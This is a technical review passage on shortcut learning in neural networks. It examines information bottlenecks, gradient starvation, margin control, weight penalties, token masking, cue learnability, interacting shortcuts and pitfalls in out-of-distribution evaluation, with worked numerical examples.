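Here q is the task classifier. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. These define a normal distribution p(z | x), from which training samples z. The KL term measures how far this distribution is from a reference distribution r. The average of the KL term is never below I(x; z), so a low average guarantees that z carries little information about x. At test time, the classifier uses the mean as z.

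Suppose z is a single number and r has mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, the KL term is zero and z carries no information about the input. If it instead outputs a mean of +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier can tell the two cases apart about 98% of the time, and the KL term is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) ≈ 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits.

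### Why a shortcut can survive compression

A shortcut such as word overlap takes few bits to encode. If the cue is right 95% of the time and the two labels are equally common, it takes 1 bit and provides 0.71 bits of information about the label. Suppose the classifier needs 10 bits about who did what to whom to get every label right. The objective, which the bottleneck minimizes, is then β − 0.71 for the cue, 10β − 1 for the grammatical information and 0 for an empty representation. At β = 0.1, these values are −0.61, 0 and 0, so the bottleneck keeps the shortcut. It keeps the grammatical information instead only if β is below about 0.03.

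The 10 bits are an assumption, and the result depends on where the bottleneck sits. If the encoder computes the label before the bottleneck, it can pass on the label alone, which takes 1 bit and gives β − 1, better than the cue at any β. But the encoder still has to learn the grammar to do this, and the bottleneck penalizes only the information that z carries.

Compression also accompanies shortcut learning when no penalty encourages compression. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones after adding a small white patch to every even digit. I(x; z) rose at first and then fell sharply, and the loss on images without the patch grew from that point on. When only some of the even digits had the patch, I(x; z) fell much less, but it settled lower the more reliable the patch was. The researchers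 found a similar pattern on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the shortcut.

They propose I(x; z) as a warning sign but did not train with a bottleneck. When a shortcut is only partly reliable, a user would probably need a run on clean data to recognise that I(x; z) was low. The estimate also applies only to infinitely wide networks. Still, the experiments are a reason for caution, because a penalty on I(x; z) rewards the kind of compression that these networks reached by using the patch.

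### Bottlenecks in language models

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, expected compression to discourage shortcuts. They hypothesized that a model needs many superficial cues to match a few deep features, so keeping the deep features takes less information. They placed a bottleneck between BERT's sentence representation and the classifier, trained on 6,000 pairs from SNLI or MNLI, and tested on 15 inference datasets.

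With either SNLI or MNLI as the training set, accuracy rose on 13 of the 15 datasets. The average gain was 5.5 points with SNLI and 3.8 with MNLI. As in some earlier work, the researchers tuned the settings separately for each test set on its own development data, which probably inflates the gains.

The hard subsets, where the hypothesis alone doesn't give the label away, allow a more direct check:

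| Training and test data | Ordinary test, BERT | Ordinary test, bottleneck | Hard subset, BERT | Hard subset, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.5 | 81.8 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| MNLI | 72.7 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 61.2 |

The robustness gap shrank from 14.8 to 13.5 points on SNLI and grew from 13.0 to 13.5 on MNLI. The bottleneck improved the model overall, but there is little sign that the model relied less on the hypothesis. A likely reason for the improvement is less overfitting, since there were so few training examples and the gain on ordinary MNLI data was larger with 200 examples (3.7 points) than with 6,000 (1.1).

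Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got a more favourable result when they probed the representation. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict MNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone. It scored 44.0% with ordinary BERT and 35.8% with the bottleneck, compared with about 33% for guessing. However, they trained this classifier on noisy samples of z, while the task classifier receives the noise-free mean at test time, so the probe may understate how much of the bias remains. The small network that the method adds to BERT also helps without the compression penalty. On three small GLUE datasets, more than half of the improvement remained when they set β to 0, which removes the penalty but keeps the network.

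Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, compress each word's vector separately, because a whole sentence has too many numbers for a reliable estimate. They maximise

I(y; T) − nβ · Σᵢ I(xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α · Σₖ I(Tₖ; Z),

where xᵢ is one of the n words, Tᵢ is its vector and Z represents the whole sentence. The last sum covers only selected "anchored" words. To find them, training computes how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each word's vector. It drops the words with the strongest reactions, which an attacker could exploit, and those with the weakest, which are probably uninformative. The remaining words, for example those ranked between 50% and 80%, should then have more influence on Z.

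InfoBERT was tested mainly against attacks, and the best evidence about a shortcut comes from Adversarial SQuAD, where a distractor sentence shares words with the question. On one version of this test, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa-large's F1 from 72.9 to 78.5, while FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors, reached 76.3. InfoBERT left F1 on ordinary SQuAD at 93.5. With models trained on SNLI and MNLI, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2% on ANLI, a set of inference pairs that people wrote to fool models, but this is still close to guessing.

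InfoBERT's largest reported gain over ordinary BERT-large, from 0% to 36.7%, was on SNLI examples selected because they fooled ordinary BERT-large. Wang and colleagues created them with TextFooler, a program that replaces words until a model makes a mistake. The 0% therefore reflects how the examples were selected, and an ordinary RoBERTa-large got 56.6% of them right. InfoBERT's main experiments don't include HANS. Compressing word vectors may do little about word overlap anyway, since a model can detect a repeated word as long as both copies keep similar vectors.

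### How one feature starves another

Some penalties change how training proceeds instead of limiting the amount of information. In a two-class problem, an example's margin m is the model's score in favour of the correct label. The loss is log(1 + e^−m), and its gradient has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.007 at m = 5. Once a shortcut has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing to learning other features.

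Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (*Gradient Starvation*, 2020) call this gradient starvation. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that, in a simplified network that behaves linearly in its parameters, this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

Their example uses points that form two interlocking half-moons. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although the boundary passed very close to some points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved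 boundary.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the model's outputs:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^−mᵢ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ mᵢ².

With λ = 0.1, an example's loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 84%. A larger margin increases the loss, so the model can't keep reducing the loss by using a strong feature to raise the margins of easy examples. It has to bring the other examples up to the same margin. In the simplified network, the penalty also removes the coupling between examples, so how much one example contributes to training no longer depends on the others. With spectral decoupling, the network learned the curved boundary on the shifted half-moons.

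Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works equally well on the test data, ignoring weaker features prevents some overfitting.

### Giving every example the same margin

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why a model uses a shortcut even when a core feature predicts every label. In one experiment, each input has a core feature of size 1 that is always right, a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, and 298 random noise features. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The training loss was about one billionth, so training had not got stuck at a poor solution.

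This happens because, when a linear model can separate the data, ordinary training moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1, with a squared size of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, with a squared size of 0.01, but gives bias-conflicting examples a margin of −1. If there is just one such example, the model can raise its margin to +1 by memorising its noise, which adds only about 4/298 = 0.013 to the squared size. Even after a correction for the effect on other examples, the shortcut plus noise needs much smaller weights than the core feature.

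Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if it is large enough, the bias-conflicting group is small enough and there are enough noise columns. This can happen even if the model has fewer parameters than training examples. They found the same dependence on the shortcut in neural networks and in linear models with an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights.

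Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins across examples. If the core feature contributes c to the margin and the shortcut contributes s, bias-aligned examples have margin c + s and bias-conflicting ones have c − s, so the two are equal only if s = 0. Noise could still make up the difference, but they prove that in their linear setting it can't do so for every example when the examples outnumber the parameters.

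Puli and colleagues' margin-control losses decrease up to a chosen margin and increase beyond it. Spectral decoupling does the same, with its minimum at 1.6 in the example above. One of the margin-control losses multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies the ordinary loss. Puli and colleagues report that margin control matches or beats two-stage methods that need more computation on several image and language tasks, and always beats them when no shortcut labels are available even for choosing settings.

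The theory does not cover some important cases. A shortcut that predicts every training label can by itself give all examples equal margins. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they may equalise margins by memorising them. The theory also assumes that the core feature determines the label, but a mislabelled example would push the model towards the same margin for the wrong answer.

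### What L1 and L2 penalties do to a shortcut

Ordinary weight penalties are simpler still. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies them in a linear model with three kinds of input. Known concepts C are features that people know to cause the label. Unknown concepts U also cause it, but nobody has identified them. Shortcuts S only correlate with it. The true label is

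Y = β_c · C + β_u · U + noise,

and the model predicts Y from C, U and S together. Because nobody can tell U from S in advance, the penalty applies to both and spares C. This approach requires people to name some core features instead of the bias.

Suppose U and S are identical in the training data and their weights must add up to 2. An L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, so it equals 2 whether the model puts all the weight on U, all of it on S or 1 on each. Because these splits tie, L1 allows the model to put all its weight on the shortcut but doesn't favor either extreme over the even split. Hong and colleagues conclude, incorrectly, that L1 will lead to one of the two extremes.

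An L2 penalty is 4 when either the core feature or the shortcut has a weight of 2 and the other has 0, but only 2 when each has a weight of 1, so it spreads the weight evenly. Strengthening the penalty shrinks both weights equally. With standardised inputs and a penalty strength of 0.5, each falls from 1 to 0.8. The model then relies less on the core feature but still gives it the same weight as the shortcut.

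An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, though Hong and colleagues also claim that it never does. Suppose Y equals U and the shortcut S has a correlation of 0.9 with U. Without a penalty, the correct weights are 1 on U and 0 on S, but an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes them to about 0.73 and 0.23. Hong and colleagues' proof shows only that certain combinations of weights shrink, not that every weight does.

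### When a weight penalty removes the shortcut exactly

When a shortcut S is an exact combination of a known concept C and an unknown concept U, S = δ_c · C + δ_u · U, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and a weak penalty determines which set the model learns. If the weights are positive, each unit of weight on S adds 1 to the L1 penalty and subtracts δ_u by reducing the weight needed on U. L1 therefore removes the shortcut if δ_u is below 1.

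Under L2, the best weight on S is β_u · δ_u/(1 + δ_u²), which is zero only if the shortcut is unrelated to the unknown concept. A causal-effect penalty is an L2 penalty that penalizes features more heavily when their estimated effect on the label is small. If it penalizes S λ times as heavily as U, the weight on S becomes β_u · δ_u/(λ + δ_u²). With β_u = 1 and δ_u = 0.8, the weight on S is 0.49 under L2 and 0.0008 under the causal-effect penalty with λ = 1,000.

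Hong and colleagues give a stricter condition for L1, δ_c + δ_u ≤ 1 for positive δ_c, because they also penalise the known concept in their proof. If all variables are standardised and the concepts are independent, the squares of δ_c and δ_u add up to 1, as with 0.6 and 0.8, so their claim that standardising makes the sum itself equal 1 is generally false.

### Synthetic and real data

The synthetic label is Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. When the shortcut was a mixture of C₁ and C₂ only, every penalty removed it, because the model could use the known concepts without being penalised. When the shortcut was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, every penalty except the causal-effect one failed. After standardisation, a weight of 2.3 on this shortcut replaces weights of 1 and 2 on the unknown concepts, which lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to 2.3, so the model uses the shortcut. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight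 is split roughly evenly between the shortcut and the unknown concepts. L1 and L2 also failed when the shortcut was the label plus noise.

In another experiment, Hong and colleagues varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with an unknown concept in the training data and removed the correlation from the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data. The EYE penalty combines L1 and L2 and favours known concepts.

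| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE did much worse than no penalty at the higher correlations, while L1 worked until the last row. The training error was close to zero in every case, so it could not be used to detect the failures. The causal-effect penalty succeeded throughout, but Hong and colleagues had specified by hand which variable was the shortcut. In practice, the penalty would depend on an estimate of each feature's effect, and a wrong estimate could protect the shortcut.

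When applied to the first layer of a nonlinear neural network, the penalties failed even for the shortcut that involved only known concepts. One likely reason is that later layers can enlarge whatever the first layer has shrunk.

On real data, the results depended on the dataset and on the penalty's strength:

- On Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label in training and contradicted it in the test, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved AUROC by almost 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.
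- On MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also made predictions worse.
- On hospital records, where the task was to predict the length of a stay in intensive care, the penalties had difficulty with ten artificial shortcuts derived from the answer.

The success on Colored MNIST needs a large qualification, because Hong and colleagues took the known concepts from a network they had trained on unbiased images. The model therefore already had features that solved the task, and someone with such a network would hardly need the penalty. For the hospital records, they counted a variable as a known concept if its correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, but correlation doesn't establish that the variable affects the length of stay.

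### Masking suspected words

*DBR*, short for divergence-based regularisation, lies between naming the bias and leaving it open. Nobody lists the shortcut words, but the method assumes that they are among the few words that influence a prediction most. It works in four steps:

1. Train BERT in the ordinary way and use an attribution method to find the three most influential tokens (words or word pieces) in each example.
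2. Train a small model to predict the label from those three tokens alone, and treat its confidence as the example's degree of shortcut use.
3. Train a new BERT, masking the three tokens with a probability equal to that degree.
4. Add a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the original and the masked text.

This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is about 0.09 bits. The penalty resembles virtual adversarial training, with masked words in place of tiny perturbations.

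The table compares DBR with ordinary training and with reweighting against a weak learner, whose scores come from Utama and colleagues:

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | DBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 2 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Quora duplicates | 91.0 | 85.2 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 57.4 | 41.8 |

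DBR gained as much as reweighting on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, and it raised accuracy on the hard subset of MNLI from 77.0% to 78.8%. The claim that it beats all other methods on HANS is slightly wrong, since another method in the same comparison scored 68.7%. On PAWS, DBR gained only about a third as much as reweighting, but it kept nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs.

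An influential word can also be a core feature, like "excellent" in a film review, and masking it then removes information the model should use. Masking with a probability is meant to limit this damage, and it did better on HANS than masking every example, which scored 67.4%. But the small model that sets the probability got 97% of a sample of MNLI right, far more than three shortcut words should allow. Its inputs are BERT's encoder vectors for those words, which probably contain information from the rest of the sentence. Its confidence may therefore reflect how easily BERT solves an example, whether or not BERT uses a shortcut.

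## Cues that are harder to learn, and several cues at once

Weak-learner methods depend on the shortcut being easy to learn. But a dataset can contain several shortcuts, and a model may learn one within a few hundred training steps and another much later. A method that removes the easy one can leave the other in place.

### Measuring how easily a model learns a cue

Learnability is how easily a model picks up a cue. The simplest way to measure it is to see which cue the model learns first. Researchers do this by testing the model repeatedly during training on examples where only one cue gives the right answer, and tracking which cue's score rises first.

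Description length puts a number on the whole process. It is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset if they already have the inputs. In online coding, the sender transmits the labels in portions. Before each new portion, both sides train the same model from scratch on the labels sent so far, then use its predictions to encode the next ones. A label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

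L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ pᵢ(yₙ | xₙ),

where pᵢ comes from the model trained on the first i portions and the inner sum covers the examples in the next portion. For the first portion, all labels count as equally likely.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and two labels. Until the model learns a cue, it gives each label a probability of 50%, so encoding the correct label takes 1 bit per example. Once it has learned the cue, it gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and encoding takes about 0.074 bits per example. If the model needs 100 examples to learn the cue, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074 ≈ 167 bits. If it needs 500 examples to learn another cue that predicts the label equally well, the total rises to 537 bits because the model takes longer to learn it.

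### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a model might use a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label. Availability covers whatever else makes the model likely to use the cue, such as its size in an image.

They built datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a core value and a shortcut value, both of which tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A value's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. An input of 100 numbers contains both values, each multiplied by an amplification factor. A larger factor makes a value more available without making it more predictive.

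The two values are correlated, so even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier would. When both values were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was right less often. This bias toward the amplified value was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

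Hermann and colleagues derive that a wide network with one hidden layer and ReLU activation is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ grows with its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%. The network is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, so 1.24 is not a threshold to expect in practice.

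Image classifiers behaved similarly. When the two values were shown as the colours of a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even if its colour was less predictive. On photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on bias-conflicting images far more than it would for the best classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes make the shortcut less available, but they require knowing that the background is the shortcut.

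### Three shortcuts in reading comprehension

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared shortcuts that occur in real data. For reading comprehension, they studied three cues:

- **Answer position:** the answer is in the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
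- **Type matching:** the passage contains only one name, date or other entity of the type that the question asks for.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on examples where answer position, word matching and type matching all lead to the answer, then tested on examples where only one of these cues does. Both models did best when only answer position worked, on SQuAD and on NaturalQuestions, another question-answering dataset. Their scores on those position-only examples also rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps. But the models did better when only word matching or only type matching worked than when none of the cues did, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

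To measure description length, Shinoda and colleagues used training sets in which only one cue works. The results are in kilobits:

| Dataset and model | Answer position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.4 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

The figures are comparable only within a dataset, because the SQuAD sets had 1,400 examples and the NaturalQuestions sets had 4,000. On NaturalQuestions, position is clearly the easiest cue. On SQuAD, the differences are small. For RoBERTa, word matching comes out easier than position on SQuAD, but the model preferred position when all three cues were available. Description length therefore doesn't always predict which cue a model will prefer.

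The order in which a model learns cues can also mislead. Shinoda and colleagues compared two cues in multiple-choice questions. One was a single word that correlates with the label, such as "and" in the RACE dataset, and the other was which option had the highest share of words in common with the passage and question. Models relied more on overlap early in training but more on the single word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that transformers may be able to detect repeated words from the start but need hundreds of steps to learn that one word goes with a label. The single word also had the shorter description length, at 0.5 kilobits compared with 4.2 for overlap, with BERT on RACE.

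In methods that use a briefly trained helper, the helper might learn the overlap cue from such data and miss the cue that the finished model relies on more.

### How many conflicting examples each cue needs

Shinoda and colleagues then asked how much bias-conflicting data it takes to stop a model from using each shortcut. They kept the training set at 5,000 examples for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE and varied the share of conflicting examples from 0% to 100%, treating one shortcut at a time. BERT did equally well on aligned and conflicting examples at these shares:

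| Shortcut | Conflicting examples needed for equal scores |
|---|---|
| Answer position (SQuAD) | 70% |
| Word correlated with the label (RACE) | 80% |
| Word overlap (RACE) | 90% |
| Word matching (SQuAD) | Aligned score higher at almost every share |
| Type matching (SQuAD) | Aligned score higher at almost every share |

Within each dataset, the cues that were harder to learn needed more conflicting examples. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of examples is not enough for word and type matching.

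But equal scores may be the wrong target. A "when" question is easier even for a careful reader if the passage contains only one date, so a gap in scores can remain even if the model uses no shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of simple grammatical tasks by Lovering and colleagues, in which models needed more conflicting examples to reach low error on those examples when the cue was easier to extract. Both findings can be true because the two studies used different targets, but there is no general rule that easier cues need fewer conflicting examples.

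This experiment changes the data but not the learner. Shinoda and colleagues suggest trying a method such as Clark and colleagues' ensembles on word and type matching, but they don't test one, so we can only infer what their results mean for model-centric methods.

### What happens to the second cue

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, two labels and two shortcuts, A and B. Each shortcut is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

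| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 810 | 90 |
| A wrong | 90 | 10 |

A is easier to learn, so a weak learner picks it up and assigns 90% probability to the label A predicts. The reweighting baseline weights each example by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the weak learner's probability for the correct label. The 900 examples where A predicts the correct label therefore get a weight of 0.1 each, and the other 100 get 0.9 each. Both groups have a total weight of 90, so A is right on only half of the weighted data and the main model gains nothing by using it.

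B gives the right answer on 90 of the 100 examples that the method now weights most heavily. Over the whole weighted dataset, it is right on (810 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.9)/180 = 90%, as before. A product of experts gives the same result, because it divides out A's 9-to-1 odds and leaves B's. Neither loss discourages the main model from using B.

The outcome changes if the two shortcuts make related mistakes. If B is right on all 100 examples where A fails and on 800 of the others, its accuracy on the weighted data rises to 94%, and the model is more likely to rely on it. If B fails on exactly the same examples as A, its accuracy falls to 50%, and the method removes both cues. Researchers can't check which case applies unless they have identified B.

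The helper may also learn both cues, as Sanh and colleagues' small BERT did with word overlap and negation. The problem arises when a cue is too hard for the helper to learn but still easier for the main model to learn than the core feature.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others. They called this problem "Whac-A-Mole". Their UrbanCars benchmark contains two shortcuts, the background and an object that tends to appear with the car.

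Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how removing a shortcut can make some predictions worse. In a simple linear model, every cue multiplies the odds of the correct label when it is right and divides them when it is wrong. Take shortcuts A and B again, each with odds of 9 to 1, and add a core feature with odds of 4 to 1. When the core feature is right, the odds in favour of the correct label are:

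| Shortcuts on the example | Model uses A and B | A removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 324 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A wrong, B right | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A right, B wrong | 4 to 1 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 1 |
| Both wrong | 4 to 81 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 1 |

Removing A makes the model fail on examples where A is right and B is wrong, because A had been cancelling B's influence. The weight on B has not changed, but the model's decisions now depend on it more. In the group where both shortcuts are wrong, the odds improve from 4:81 to 4:9, although the model still gets it wrong. Alavi proves that in this setting, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The model gets every group right once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so they don't always all have to be removed.

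The table also shows a problem with testing, which Alavi describes for models trained on noiseless data. A model that uses both shortcuts fails only when both are wrong, so someone who starts with ordinary examples and changes one cue at a time could conclude that the model relies on neither.

Alavi studies edits to the training data, such as randomly replacing backgrounds, rather than changes to the learner. But a well-calibrated product of experts against A would remove the same 9-to-1 odds, so the table should apply to it too. In simulations with edited data, 98.4% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred. When only half of the training inputs were edited, 35% occurred, because the shortcuts kept some of their weight. A debiasing loss that only partly removes a shortcut may therefore cause fewer such drops, but it also leaves the model relying more on the shortcut.

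Alavi reports the predicted pattern in deep networks too, including networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating.

### A case where other cues weakened too

*Invisible Shortcuts* reports the opposite effect for cues that people can't normally see. Photographs contain traces of their JPEG compression, resizing and camera that can correlate with the subject. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

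The study added a linear layer to a trained image encoder and trained the layer against an adversary that predicted the JPEG settings from the layer's output. The layer learned to make the adversary's predictions uniform while keeping its output close to the original representation. The only bias labels were the JPEG settings.

To measure distraction by JPEG compression or resizing, the researchers compared accuracy when images of the right class shared the test image's processing with accuracy when images of the wrong classes did. They used a similar comparison for the type of camera. The differences for a ResNet-50, in percentage points, were:

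| Trace | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Resizing | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Camera type | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.2%. Some traces remained, and a new classifier could identify the JPEG setting of 31.2% of the images, compared with 37.3% before and about 17% by guessing.

*Invisible Shortcuts* presents this as contradicting the Whac-A-Mole result, but both can be right. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine patterns in the pixels, so a layer that suppresses one of these traces may well suppress the others. A background and a nearby object have less in common. Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. When the researchers made JPEG settings correlate with the image's class during training, the network also became better at identifying resizing and camera makers. The study is therefore good evidence that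 an adversary can weaken unnamed cues that resemble the named one, but it doesn't test whether reliance on visible cues such as backgrounds increased.

### Seven biases in question answering

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured how much question-answering models rely on seven cues, including the answer's position, its length, its distance from words in the question and the number of entities of the right type in the passage.

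For each cue, they split the test questions into two groups, such as short and long answers, and scored the model on 100 random samples from each. They measured bias as the lower end of the better group's score range minus the upper end of the worse group's. If the better group scores between 84% and 88% and the worse group between 70% and 75%, the bias is 9 points. This is a cautious estimate because it ignores differences that chance could explain. They measured the same gap for human annotators, since some questions are harder for everyone.

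Mikula and colleagues applied debiasing methods, including learned-mixin, to each cue separately. The methods could reduce a model's reliance on the chosen cue, but this did not reliably improve its scores on other question-answering datasets. In many cases, both the measured bias and those scores fell. In others, a model that relied more on the cue scored much higher on the other datasets.

One explanation is that the datasets share their shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues found that models trained on different question-answering datasets often relied on the same cues to a similar degree. A model that stops using a shared cue can therefore score lower on a new dataset even if it has become less biased. The findings also fit the two-cue example, in which removing one shortcut leaves another in use, but better scores on other datasets can't show whether that happened. Checking would require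 measuring the model's reliance on all seven cues separately, before and after removing each one.

Changing the data worked well here too. Training on AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a model, was among the most effective ways to reduce the known biases.

### Methods for several biases

If people can name all the shortcuts, one bias-only model can include them. In reading comprehension, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed modelling several biases at once, as Shinoda and colleagues note.

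In the case with 1,000 examples, a helper that uses both A and B gives the correct label a probability of about 99% when both are right, 50% when they disagree and 1% when both are wrong. With the same weighting, the 180 examples on which the shortcuts disagree carry 82% of the total weight. The main model no longer gains from either shortcut, but it learns mostly from fewer than a fifth of the examples. Each additional shortcut would reduce this evidence further.

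*MiMu* (2025) presents a method intended to reduce, but not eliminate, transformers' reliance on several shortcuts. When strong and weak shortcuts occurred together, performance was between the results for each alone. The paper suggests that the weak shortcut may have made the model rely less on the strong one. It also notes that the method works on individual pixels or tokens, while a single token may carry information about several shortcuts. It leaves open how shortcuts interact and how to handle unknown ones, so it doesn't solve the Whac-A-Mole problem.

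*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that tests of such methods usually check whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts, which doesn't show that it has switched to features relevant to the task.

### Training noise as a remedy

Changing how a model trains might weaken a shortcut even if nobody has identified it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat each training example as a player in a game, pushing the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Under their assumptions, full-dataset updates eventually favour the shortcut, while updates from small random batches favour the core feature. The analysis assumes one core feature, one shortcut and a separate part of the network for each, so it doesn't cover data with more than one shortcut.

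Li and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the images and the digit's class for 17%, and the network learned colour first. It scored 97.1% on ordinary test data when trained on the full dataset at every step, and 98.1% when trained in batches of 128. Because the test data had the same colour bias as the training data, this one-point difference is weak evidence about the shortcut. However, they report that smaller batches also reduced the network's reliance on colour over digit when they measured it directly. But small batches are already standard in deep learning, and networks trained with them still learn shortcuts.

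Li and colleagues also prove that some shortcut exists whenever a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The proof constructs the shortcut from the model's own predictions, so the result isn't evidence for undiscovered cues and doesn't identify a cue in the data that a debiasing method could remove.

A model may have to learn more of an unknown shortcut before it can identify it as misleading, and by then the shortcut may be hard to unlearn. A separate weak learner avoids this problem only for the cues it learns.

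## What the test scores show and what they hide

Researchers usually infer that a model relies less on a shortcut when it scores higher on test data where the shortcut fails. But the score can also rise because they tuned the method on those data, because the method exploits how the test was built, or because a training run happened to go well.

### Settings chosen on the test set

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary validation data are a poor guide to the strength of the entropy penalty they add to learned-mixin, because the shortcut works on those data. They suggest tuning the penalty on data with a related but not identical shift. None of their datasets came with such data, so they followed earlier work and tuned on the test set.

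This caveat applies only to the version with the penalty. The plain product and learned-mixin have no such setting, and Clark and colleagues did not retune the main models or stop their training early.

### Inverting the answers in VQA-CP

Tuning on the test set is especially misleading when the test differs from the training data in a simple, known way. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows that VQA-CP is such a test. Its makers grouped the questions by their opening words and answer, then assigned each group to the training or the test set, so answers that are common for a type of question in training are rare in the test, and vice versa.

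Suppose 90% of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". A program that inverts the training frequencies and guesses "no" 90% of the time will answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions correctly without using the rest of the question or the image.

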